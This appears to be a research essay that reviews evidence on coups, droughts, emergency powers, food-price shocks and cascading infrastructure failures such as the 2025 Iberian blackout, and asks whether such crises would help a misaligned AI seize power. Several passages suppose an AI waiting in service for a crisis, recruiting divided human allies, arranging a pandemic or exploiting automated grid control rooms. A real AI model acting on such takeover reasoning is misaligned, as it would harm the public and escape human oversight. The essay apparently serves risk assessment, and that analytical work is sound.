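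It is hard to tell how much of the link between recessions and coups is causal, because a failing government can produce both. To address this, the political scientist Nam Kyu Kim tried to isolate the changes in growth that came from rainfall and temperature, which plotters can't influence. By this method, a fall in growth of 6–8 percentage points raised the chance of a coup attempt by about 9–11 percentage points. In ordinary comparisons, the same fall raised it by at most 0.6 points.

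Kim attributes some of this gap to bad GDP data in poor countries, which would hide a real effect in the ordinary comparisons. But the weather estimate could easily be too high, because a drought may also raise food prices or push young men into the cities, and Kim's method counts the results of these changes as effects of growth. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, and even the direction may depend on the period. An early draft by Krishnarajan, *Economic growth and coup attempts*, found a significant link after the Cold War but not during it.

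Kim also found that lasting shocks to income, which he measured through oil prices, had little effect on coups. His explanation is that any downturn makes a government easier to overthrow, but a lasting one also makes the country less worth controlling. The same could be true of an AI that wanted computing power, since it would gain little from taking over a country whose data centres no longer had electricity.

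### Droughts and democracy

People who want more freedom can also take advantage of a weak government. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) compared rainfall with political change in sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. It found that a temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance that an autocracy became a democracy by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 3.6% a year. A year with 10% less rain reduced income by about 0.8%, which would have raised that chance to roughly 4.6%. Madagascar held free elections after a severe drought in 1990, and Mali did so in 1992.

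Brückner and Ciccone explain this with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When incomes fall, people have less to lose by confronting the regime. The regime could promise them better policies, but they know it can break that promise once the rain returns. They therefore hold out for institutions that are harder to take away. The theory predicts that drought will have little effect where farming is a small part of the economy and drought barely reduces income, and Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect in such countries.

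The result depends on how one measures drought. Burke and Leigh (2010) used year-to-year changes in rainfall to study income growth and democratic transitions. Brückner and Ciccone argue that this method can't test the theory, which is about whether rainfall is low compared with what people expect in future. When they tried year-to-year changes themselves, the effect was positive, negative or insignificant depending on the measure of democracy.

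In an earlier version of the paper, Brückner and Ciccone also found that rainfall had no effect on moves from democracy to autocracy. So the crises in their sample mostly hurt whoever was in power, which in an autocracy was the autocrat. Who gained depended on who was prepared. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI risk, describes how the Bolsheviks seized Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations in 1917 while rival parties failed to agree on a response. A misaligned AI might be better prepared for a crisis than anyone else, but a crisis could also give people who had already drafted strict AI laws a chance to pass them.

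### Emergency powers

Leaders can use a crisis to take more power. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A state of emergency lets a leader bypass the usual constraints while appearing to respect the constitution. In March 2020, the Hungarian parliament allowed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to rule by decree indefinitely because of COVID-19 (V-Dem, *Pandemic Backsliding*).

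An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%. The main difficulty in interpreting either figure is that the emergency may be a symptom of a democracy that was already failing, as well as something that makes it fail faster. For example, a leader who plans to dismantle democracy has good reason to declare an emergency first.

If even part of the effect is causal, it is more relevant to AI than the coup figures in one respect: nobody has to defeat the government, because people hand over power legally and then struggle to get it back. Officials who gave an AI system control of food or electricity during a crisis would be doing something similar. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites the Manchu conquest of China as an example. After rebels captured Beijing in 1644 and the emperor killed himself, one of his generals let the Manchus through a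 pass in the Great Wall so that they would help him defeat the rebels. They did, and then put their own emperor on the throne.

### How much carries over to AI

Famous conquests are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that succeeded. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But the Spaniards failed further north, and Barnett notes that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, which he attributes largely to disease. The successes show that a small force can win, but not how often one wins or how much a crisis improves its odds.

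The coup studies avoid this problem by including quiet years, and some include failed attempts. But they mostly describe countries unlike the United States, where an AI takeover might well begin. According to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, over 90% of coups have occurred under governments that weren't democracies. The United States is a rich democracy with no recent history of successful coups, and a recession might do far less to weaken its government.

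Allies are a more promising comparison. The conquistadors could not have won without them, and an AI without robots would also need people to guard buildings, repair machines and deal with anyone who resisted. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers. A country on the edge of civil war would contain many people willing to accept such help. They might think they were using the AI, just as the Tlaxcalans, who sheltered Cortés after his defeat, thought they were using him against an older enemy. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans. Once an AI had enough robots, it would no longer need a divided society.

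An AI that people already use throughout the economy would in some ways resemble an army officer more than a conquistador. Pizarro was lucky to arrive just after a civil war, but an officer is already in place and can wait for a crisis before acting. An AI could also wait for one if its developers kept it in service long enough.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could also arrange a pandemic to coincide with its takeover attempt. The smallpox in Peru falls somewhere between luck and planning. Spaniards brought it to the Americas unintentionally, and it killed an emperor and started a civil war years before Pizarro took advantage of the result. The nearest equivalent for AI is Bales's polycrisis, in which the damage comes before any takeover attempt.

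## Whether food-price shocks weaken states enough to matter

A drought can make a coup or a revolt more likely in the country it hits, and the world grain market can spread some of the damage to countries that had plenty of rain. One bad harvest could therefore strain many governments at once. Whether this makes misaligned AI more dangerous depends largely on which governments are strained.

### From a bad harvest to a price spike

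World harvests are steadier than national ones. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) covers crop production from 1961 to 2023. In a typical country's worst year, production fell by about 30%, usually because of drought. Global production rarely fell by more than 5%.

Even a 5% fall can raise prices sharply, because people cut back on most other things before they cut back on staple foods. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly how many per cent less people buy when the price rises by 1%. Suppose it is 0.2 for grain. Let $q$ be the supply that reaches buyers and $d$ the amount they would want at the old price, both as shares of a normal year. The price then changes by a factor of

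$$\frac{P_1}{P_0} = \left(\frac{d}{q}\right)^{1/0.2} = \left(\frac{d}{q}\right)^5$$

A 5% harvest failure might develop like this (all the figures are assumptions):

| What happens | $q$ | $d$ | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored grain covers most of the shortfall | 0.98 | 1.00 | 11% |
| There is no spare grain in storage | 0.95 | 1.00 | 29% |
| People also try to buy 5% more than usual | 0.95 | 1.05 | 65% |
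| Exporters also ban some sales, which costs importing countries another tenth of their normal supply | 0.85 | 1.05 | 188% |

Stored grain absorbs the start of a shock, but the world rarely stores more than a year's supply, so a second bad harvest tends to hurt more than the first. Once stocks run low, prices have to rise until some buyers cut back, because farmers can't produce much more before the next season.

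Households then make the shortage worse by stocking up. British supermarket shelves emptied in spring 2020 although the country had enough food (Jones, Bridle and colleagues, 2023, *Scoping Potential Routes to UK Civil Unrest via the Food System*). Millers had plenty of flour, but they normally sold it to bakeries in tankers or 16 kg sacks and couldn't fill small bags fast enough.

When governments ban food exports to keep prices low at home, importers have to compete for what other exporters sell, which gives those exporters a reason to impose bans of their own. *International crop trade networks* (2019), which reconstructs 21 years of trade among 176 countries, finds that rice is especially prone to such cascades. India accounted for about a third of the world's rice trade when it restricted its exports, and rice prices rose by double-digit percentages over the following year, according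 to *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024).

In the example, the price in importing countries nearly triples although the world has lost only 5% of its grain. People in the countries that banned exports would pay much less. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. With no spare grain, the 5% shortfall would raise the price by 14% instead of 29% if the elasticity were 0.4, and by 67% if it were 0.1.

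### Do high prices cause riots?

Food prices peaked twice around 2010, and unrest followed both times. In 2008 people rioted over food more than 60 times in 30 countries, and in Haiti the riots led to the prime minister's removal. Prices then fell, but a heatwave in Russia in 2010 ruined much of the country's wheat crop and helped push them up again. The second peak coincided with the Arab Spring.

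Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, compared the dates of reported riots with the food price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which tracks the international prices of a basket of foods. They found that riots clustered when the index was above 210, and put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in ten million. They had warned the American government about food prices and unrest on 13 December 2010, four days before Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in Tunisia and started the Arab Spring.

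Their explanation is that people put up with a bad government as long as it provides basic security. When they can't afford food, they have little left to lose, and almost any incident can start a revolt. The protesters may also demand many other things, which hides the part that food played.

The warning was impressive, but the tiny probability is misleading because riots in the same year aren't independent. Protesters copy one another across borders, and Lagi and colleagues' data contain only two big price peaks. When they counted the Arab Spring as one event, the probability that it fell in a period of high prices by chance was just under 6%. Over a hundred countries also faced the same world prices in 2008 without a food riot.

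Later events weaken the case for the threshold. *South African Riots* (2013), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the index had hovered around the threshold since mid-2011, so it could hardly predict when or where people would riot. The index reached a record in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but no wave of uprisings like the Arab Spring followed. (FAO has changed the index's base period since the threshold of 210 was set, so today's values can't be compared with it.) Protesters did force out Sri Lanka's president in July 2022, but the country had also run out of foreign currency and fuel.

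An analysis from the Center for Climate & Security (2014) argues that FAO's index is the wrong measure, because families don't buy food at world prices. It instead uses monthly changes in consumer food prices in 47 African countries, which are closer to what people in cities pay. Local prices can differ greatly from world prices, since a government can subsidise bread or a good local harvest can keep it cheap.

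Another difficulty is that unrest can raise food prices, for example when rioters block a port. In *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest*, the economist Marc Bellemare addressed this by using natural disasters, which can push up food prices but can't be caused by rioters. In monthly international data for 1990 to 2011, he found that rising food prices led to more unrest, while volatile prices did not. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a threshold on a chart. However, his method assumes that disasters affect unrest only through food prices, and people may also protest about a botched rescue effort. Because the data are international, they can't show which governments are in danger.

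Hunger alone is a poor guide to how much a food-price shock will weaken a state. When the geographer Evan Fraser interviewed people in Cameroon about the food riots there, they blamed ruthless merchants, according to the Arrell Food Institute's *rise of the food riot*. Britons accepted rationing during the world wars, when food was much scarcer than in Cameroon's shops in 2008, probably in part because everyone had to share the burden. A competent government can therefore get through a severe shortage, but even a fairly mild shortage may lead to riots if people distrust their government.

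Natalini, Bravo and Jones (2017), in *Global food security and food riots*, try to capture this with an agent-based model, which simulates many separate actors responding to one another. The actors are 213 countries that trade food along real trade routes. Poor food supplies raise the international price, and that price and each country's political fragility together determine how likely a riot is. The model doesn't yet include government responses, which is a serious gap. Lagi and colleagues note that some governments controlled food prices in 2011 after the unrest of 2008, and think things would have been much worse otherwise. The model also doesn't cover what happens after a riot, and most governments survive one.

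### What British food experts expect

Riots large enough that they might weaken a rich country are rare, so researchers have little data on them. Jones and colleagues therefore surveyed 58 experts between April and June 2023 about civil unrest in which more than 30,000 people in Britain, or about one in 2,000, suffer violent injuries within a year. That is roughly ten times the rate in the London riots of 2011.

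| Chance of such unrest | Experts who chose it, next 10 years |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 14% |
| 5–20% | 45% |
| 20–50% | 38% |
| 50–80% | 3% |

The experts' average answer is about 21%, using the midpoint of each range. Over 50 years, 45% of them chose 20–50%, and about a third chose something higher. The British government's National Risk Register puts the likelihood of public disorder at only 1–5%, but it uses a different definition.

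These figures cover unrest from any cause, not just food. The experts first judged how likely the unrest was, and only then which kind of food problem would have contributed if it happened, so the survey can't show how much of the 21% comes from food. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most participants worked on food systems and that they answered soon after a pandemic and during the war in Ukraine.

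Over 80% of the experts thought a distribution problem was a more likely cause than a national shortage over the next ten years. Two-thirds named extreme weather as one of the most likely reasons for such a problem, and 40–50% named trade restrictions, strikes or a financial crash. About 20% chose "computer virus, rogue AI or similar", and if they are right, AI could cause a food crisis as well as take advantage of one.

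### If the big exporters fail

During an ordinary price spike, there is still plenty of food for people who can pay. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) examines how trade would change after a much worse shock. Its model covers wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat.

Jehn and colleagues compare two catastrophes. In one, India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war with 250 weapons, and 37 million tonnes of soot block enough sunlight to cool the world for years. In the other, a solar storm, a cyberattack or an extreme pandemic stops industry worldwide, and farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. They chose a war that would reduce the median country's wheat yield about as much as the industrial collapse would, so that they could compare the effects on trade.

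| Crop | Imports lost after industrial collapse | Imports lost after the nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% in most countries, and 40–60% in some African and European ones | Up to 100% in countries such as Norway, Mongolia and the United States |
| Rice | 20–30% in most countries | 30–50% |
| Maize | Similar losses across the world | Most or all in nearly every northern country, while South America, much of Africa and Southeast Asia keep some |
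| Soya beans | 20–40% in most countries | Much like wheat, but also severe in Southeast Asia and Oceania, which buy from America |

The war would damage trade more because the cold would be worst at high northern latitudes, where many of the biggest exporters are. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. Türkiye would lose about 8 million tonnes of wheat imports. If both catastrophes happened together, many countries would lose 70–100% of their food imports.

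The percentages cover only lost imports, so they are a poor measure of hunger. America normally exports far more wheat than it imports, so losing all its wheat imports would matter much less than the damage to its own fields. For a country that imports most of its wheat, losing 30% of those imports could be a disaster.

The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that a country whose harvest falls by 30% cuts its exports by 30%, and that no country finds a new supplier. Governments would probably keep more food at home, as India did, which would leave importers worse off than in the table. But importers could ration food or feed less grain to animals. Jehn and colleagues leave out prices and other economic effects, so their work can't be combined directly with the research on riots.

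They also cite an estimate that there is an 80% chance that simultaneous failures in several major farming regions will cut the world's harvest by at least a tenth in some year this century. That is about 2% a year, which is consistent with how rare large global falls have been since 1961, but they call such numbers highly uncertain. With the elasticity of 0.2 assumed earlier and no stocks to draw on, a 10% loss would raise prices by about 69%, before any panic buying or export bans.

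### Prices and fertiliser in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel has strained the food system since late February 2026. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a third of all traded urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, according to Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). The World Bank reports in *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* that urea prices rose to their highest level since 2022. By July, crop prices were at a three-year high, which Prior (2026), in *Hormuz Closure And Black Sea Attacks Drive Crop Prices To Three-Year High*, attributes to the Iran war, attacks in the Black Sea and extreme weather.

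Prices have eased since then. FAO put its food price index at 132.0 for November, down 1.3% from October. It was still 5.4% higher than a year earlier, but 17.6% below the record of March 2022. Maize became cheaper, while rice rose 4.8% in a month. FAO expects world cereal trade to shrink by 4% in the 2026/27 season because Egypt, Morocco and Türkiye had good wheat harvests and need to import less, as 李 (2026) explains in *联合国粮农组织：11月全球食品价格指数环比下降1.3%*.

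The harvest helps explain why a large shock to fertiliser hasn't become a large shock to food. FAO forecasts that farmers will produce 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026, 1.7% less than the year before but still slightly more than the 2,974 million it expects people to use. The world therefore shouldn't have to run down its stocks, which is how price spikes usually begin.

Fertiliser prices take time to affect food supplies, however, so 2027 could be worse. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) found in September that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but phosphate remained expensive and the sulphur needed to make it was scarce. In October a UN official warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless America and Iran agreed within weeks on a plan to ship fertiliser through the strait (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure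 to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*). FAO thinks South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize because of high costs and the risk of bad weather from El Niño.

The political effects of the shock are harder to identify. *Will Iranians revolt as economic pain deepens?*, by Stephen N R, reports that Iran's government was preparing for unrest in August, but the main grievances were inflation, sanctions and fuel prices. A country at war has many reasons for unrest, so Iran is weak evidence of how higher fertiliser prices affect governments elsewhere.

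### Which states would matter for AI

The governments that fell during past price spikes had little to do with advanced AI. In 2011 protesters or rebels removed the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, and Syria slid into civil war. None of these countries has a leading AI company or a factory for advanced chips, and neither does Haiti or Sri Lanka. Egypt's large army stayed intact and took power itself.

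American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems, and both countries grow most of their own staple food. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are important to the chip supply, import most of their wheat and maize, but they are rich enough to outbid poorer buyers. If food prices rise by 30%, a family that spends half its income on food needs another 15% of its income to buy the same food, while a family that spends a tenth needs another 3%. In rich countries, the price of bread also rises by a much smaller percentage than the price of wheat, because most of the price of a loaf covers baking, transport and wages.

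Some people in rich countries go hungry, but this doesn't necessarily weaken the state. Jones and colleagues cite a finding that a quarter of British households with children struggled to afford or obtain enough food in September 2022. Britain had strikes that winter, but its government could still collect taxes, run a police force and regulate companies. Voters angry about prices may throw out a government, but that doesn't count as strain if the next one can respond to threats just as well.

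The world food market has also been fairly sturdy. When the war in Ukraine cut off one of the main grain-exporting regions in 2022, countries found other suppliers, though at great expense. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) concludes that the trade network was impaired but didn't break apart. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* notes that famines often happen because poor people can't get food that exists. The countries with the most AI, which tend to be rich, are therefore usually among the last to go short.

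Wealth protects a country from food shortages only while others have food to sell. After the nuclear war that Jehn and colleagues model, Japan and South Korea could find almost no wheat outside Australia at any price. America would be better placed because its large food reserves and varied industry would give it time to produce food in other ways. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) relies on both in studying how America might survive without farming, though it assumes undamaged infrastructure. A catastrophe that starved the chip-making countries would probably also stop much of AI development, so it is unclear whether it would raise or lower the risk from AI.

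A more ordinary food crisis could still matter if it happened in a nuclear-armed country. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, a large army and many people too poor to absorb a big rise in bread prices. If food riots helped bring down its government and the crisis led to a war with India, the great powers might have little attention left for an agreement on AI. The war could cause a far bigger food crisis than the one that started it. Each step is possible, but nobody has estimated how likely the sequence is.

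The British experts expect food distribution to fail before supply does, which makes the hypothetical government that let an AI system plan its food rations more plausible. A rich country's government could do the same without coming close to collapse. A poor country's government might be more tempted, but an AI that gained control there would have few data centres available.

Researchers have modelled only the early steps in this chain. Jehn and colleagues simulate how lost harvests reduce trade. *Understanding agricultural market dynamics in times of crisis* (Kuhla, Kubiczek and Otto, 2025) simulates how grain markets respond to export restrictions and simultaneous harvest failures. Natalini and colleagues model the chain as far as riots, and Bellemare estimates the effect of prices on unrest from historical data. The evidence that riots weaken states comes mostly from individual cases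 such as Egypt and Sri Lanka, and the step from a weakened state to AI takeover is pure inference.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a severe food crisis affects one year in ten and raises the chance of an AI takeover in that year by a tenth, because distracted governments make worse decisions. Food crises would then increase the total risk by about 1%, for example from 10% to 10.1%. For food to matter as much as Ord thinks great-power war does, the crises would have to be much more frequent or do far more damage to the few governments that oversee advanced AI.

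## How infrastructure failures spread, and whom they hurt

A food crisis does most of its damage in poor countries, which have few data centres and no leading AI company. A long blackout could cripple a rich country too. It would cut power to the machines that AI runs on, so it might weaken a misaligned AI as well as the people who would have to stop it. Which side would lose more depends mainly on how far the failure spreads and how long it lasts.

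### What stops when the power stops

Without electricity, water companies can't run their pumps, trains stop, and petrol stations can't get fuel out of their tanks. Phone masts work until their batteries run down, often within hours. Shops can't take cards, because payment terminals need electricity and a data connection. The grid also depends on some of the services it supplies. Its control rooms need data links to power stations, and its repair crews need phones, fuel and clear roads.

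*A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) reports an estimate that, after a disaster, the return of power accounted for 89% of the recovery in water systems, 93% in telecoms and 77% in hospitals. The review also cites a simulation in which power cuts from hurricanes reduced the resilience of the drinking-water supply by nearly half.

These figures measure how much other services depend on the grid, but not how easily a failure elsewhere can bring the grid down. A failure can grow by passing back and forth only if the grid also depends on those services.

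### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known model of how these failures spread. The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node (a station or a computer) works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network, which I'll call the core.

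Suppose some power stations fail at random. Their computers lose power and fail too. A few of the remaining stations are now cut off from the core of the grid, so they and their computers stop working. This cuts off more computers, which disables more stations, and the process continues until no more stations or computers fail.

Let $p$ be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, $k$ the average number of links per node within each network, and $P$ the share still working at the end. In a large random network, the chance that a node has no link to the core is $e^{-kP}$. For a single network on its own,

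$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)$$

With two interdependent networks, a node must have a link to the core in both, so

$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)^2$$

A dead network, with $P = 0$, solves both equations. The first also has a solution above zero if $p$ is greater than $1/k$. For the second, write $u = kP$, which gives

$$kp = \frac{u}{(1 - e^{-u})^2}$$

The right-hand side is never smaller than about 2.4554, a value it reaches when $u$ is about 1.2564. So the two networks can keep a working core only if $p$ is at least $2.4554/k$. (The preprint's abstract gives the constant as 2.445, which appears to be a misprint, since the derivation in the paper also gives 2.4554.)

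A single network with an average of four links per node falls apart once it has lost 75% of its nodes, because $1/4$ of them, or 25%, must remain to keep it connected. Two interdependent networks with the same average fall apart after losing about 39%, because $2.4554/4$, or about 61%, must remain.

Interdependent networks also fail more suddenly than single ones. The core of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as it loses nodes, and after a 39% loss it would still contain about 54% of the original nodes. In the interdependent pair, about 31% of the nodes are still working just before the threshold, and almost none just after it. An operator watching the number of working stations would get little warning.

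Backup power can make a collapse less abrupt. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews what happens when some nodes can work without a partner in another network, as a server with an emergency generator can work without the power grid. The networks collapse abruptly if 80% of the nodes still need a partner, but decline gradually, much as a single network would, if only 10% do.

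Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model with a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout in September 2003. In their simulation, one power station fails and turns off four servers, three more servers lose their connection, and the failure eventually spreads to more than half the system. The simulation links each server to the nearest power station, so it is a poor guide to what happened in Italy.

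### Why real grids behave differently

When a power line fails, its power shifts to other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures based only on a network's shape with a simulation of power flows, and concluded that the shape alone can mislead.

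The abstract model also leaves out that grids have communications networks in order to stop failures. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) added this function to a simulation of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes. After a random 5% of the nodes failed, a control centre could detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before those lines failed too.

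Korkali and colleagues modeled three versions of a power grid coupled to a communications network. In the first, the communications equipment had reliable batteries and kept working through a power cut. In the second, it was likely to fail where the power had failed. In both, the grid survived better when the communications network covered more of it. More coupling made things worse only in the third version, where losing a communications node immediately cut off the generators and customers at that point. They consider that version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid it.

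The two models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether a power station stops when its computer does. A station that can carry on without its computer gets the benefits of coupling with much less of the danger. In the more realistic simulation, though, the Polish grid without any communications network was considerably more fragile than a simple contagion model suggested.

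Korkali and colleagues also assume that failures are random and that the control centre tries to help. If a misaligned AI ran the control centre, or an attacker got into it, the links used to protect the grid could be used to damage it instead. Coupling that makes a grid safer in storms could therefore make it more vulnerable to misaligned AI.

Connections between grids involve a similar trade-off. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models nodes that each carry a limited load and pass it to their neighbours when overloaded. It applies the model to two real grids in the southeastern United States and to simplified random networks. In the random networks, adding some connections between two networks cut the chance of a very large cascade in one of them by about 70%, because the other absorbed its excess load. With too many connections,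 the risk rose again, because the other network's excess load could also spill into it. A number of connections that suited one network still allowed bigger cascades across the two together.

Some recent modelling suggests that failures can stay roughly in proportion to the original damage. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) simulated outages and found that more communications equipment failed when more substations were damaged, but the network as a whole didn't collapse.

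A diagram of which services depend on which shows where a failure could spread, but not whether it will. Hospitals need electricity, for example, but that doesn't show that a blackout would bring down a government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need a separate explanation. This is a reasonable objection to scenarios like Kasirzadeh's, in which a blackout leads to financial collapse, riots and war.

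### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply within about half a minute of the first big disconnection. The investigation is unusually thorough because European law required a panel of experts to reconstruct what happened. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, sets out the findings.

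The trouble began late that morning, when the voltage in Spain started to fluctuate. Soon after noon, the grid went through two bouts of oscillation. Operators calmed them by switching on more lines and sending less power to France. But lines that carry less power tend to have a higher voltage, so these measures raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range.

| Time | What happened |
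|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary (alternating-current) lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
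| 12:33:24 | The remaining direct-current link stopped sending power to France |

Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, including smaller plants, by 12:33:18, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Many of the plants had been helping to hold the voltage down. Each one that disconnected to protect itself let the voltage rise further, which made others more likely to disconnect. The emergency system then cut off customers automatically. This helps when a grid is short of power, but it couldn't stop a cascade caused by excess voltage.

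ENTSO-E found several causes. Solar and wind plants didn't help control the voltage because the rules didn't require them to, and some conventional plants did less than they should have. Spain also allowed voltages close to the level at which plants disconnect. Its operators had to manually switch on the equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

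Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, while France lost 7 MW. Portugal's transmission grid was restored by 00:22 the next morning, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's by 04:00, about 16 hours after it.

The failure didn't spread further because protective equipment cut the connections to the rest of the European grid, which had no significant disturbance. The same connections later helped Spain restart. A power station usually needs outside electricity before it can generate its own, so operators drew power from France and Morocco and used the few plants that can start unaided. According to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, some of those plants failed to start.

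During the blackout, the power links to other countries helped most by disconnecting at the right time. Spain and Portugal later asked the European Union for help building more of them, but Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said doubling the connection capacity wouldn't have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery, The Sun Malaysia reports.

### Who died, and what the day shows about strain

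Eight people reportedly died because of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The real number was probably higher, since few death certificates would mention a power cut. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* compares actual deaths with the number expected for that week, given the weather and the holidays. It finds 167 extra deaths in Spain over the following two days (uncertainty range 28 to 300), especially among women aged 85 and over. Portugal also lost all its power but had no clear excess, so the harm seems to depend on more than the loss of power.

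Millions of people lost power in the blackout, but both states kept functioning and the grid was back by the next morning. A misaligned AI that needed weeks to recruit allies and take over institutions would gain almost nothing from such a short crisis.

The response to a blackout could matter more. The events of 28 April moved too fast for operators working by hand, and the experts sensibly recommend replacing manual steps with automatic ones. A simple automatic switch can control voltage without any AI. But because no human can react in two seconds, a grid company could reasonably go further and let an AI system run the control room. That would make the grid more resilient to ordinary accidents, though it would also leave the company more exposed to a misaligned AI.

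Shared software could also weaken the kind of protection that kept the failure in Spain from spreading to the rest of Europe. The connections to France opened correctly partly because whatever had gone wrong in Spain hadn't also disabled the equipment that opened them. Suppose a fault has to get past three safety systems, each of which fails one time in ten. The fault gets past all three one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they all use the same AI model and fail for the same reason.

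### If the power stays off for months

Spain could restart quickly because its neighbours had power and most of its equipment was intact. A global catastrophic infrastructure loss, in which much of the world loses electricity and industry for months or longer, would remove both advantages. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) discusses how this might happen. An extreme solar storm or several nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could destroy transformers across continents, and a coordinated cyberattack might disable many grids at once.

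Replacing a large transformer can take months or years. In 2013, someone with a rifle disabled 17 transformers at a California substation that supplied Silicon Valley, and repairs took about a month even though the rest of the country was working normally.

A severe pandemic could shut down the grid without damaging any equipment. In a scenario that Denkenberger and colleagues describe, so many workers are ill or afraid to come in that storm damage goes unrepaired. Small blackouts accumulate over several weeks until supply and demand are so far out of balance that power stations shut down, and there aren't enough staff to restart them. Phones, water and fuel production then fail, which stops deliveries of the parts needed to repair the grid. The failures feed back on each other, as in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, but slowly enough that people have days or weeks to intervene.

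Food would be the worst problem. The world has only a few months' supply in storage, and modern farms need fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that yields of the main crops would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, while farmers could still ration their stocks of these supplies. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35–48% below normal. The losses would be largest where farming is highly industrial, such as Europe and much of the Americas, and smaller in most of Africa.

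Even these harvests might in principle be enough to feed everyone. Denkenberger and colleagues put pre-industrial productivity at about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare per year. On the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, that comes to nearly 2 billion tonnes, or about 2,600 calories per person per day, before subtracting seed, animal feed and spoilage. Getting the food to cities without lorries would be harder than growing it, so many people would probably starve while food existed elsewhere. Trade would also shrink, as it does in the models of Jehn and colleagues.

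Denkenberger and colleagues think that a loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They worry more that civilisation might not recover, for example because earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels and minerals. They also expect that losing industry would considerably delay artificial general intelligence.

### Do people or AI lose more?

People can live without electricity, as nearly everyone did until the late nineteenth century, but an AI can't run without it. An AI also needs data centres with cooling, network connections to reach the outside world, and new chips as old ones wear out. People do most of the work of maintaining and supplying these things, and those people need food and water.

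A blackout may favour either humans or a misaligned AI, depending on where the power fails and for how long. Data centres usually have diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or more, but most homes and many government offices don't. An AI can also run in several countries at once, whereas a government can't move its police force abroad.

| Blackout | Effect on people | Effect on AI systems |
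|---|---|---|
| One country, one day | Transport, payments and many offices stop | Local data centres run on generators, and those abroad carry on |
| One country, several weeks | Water and food supplies fail, and the government struggles | Local data centres need regular fuel deliveries, and those abroad carry on |
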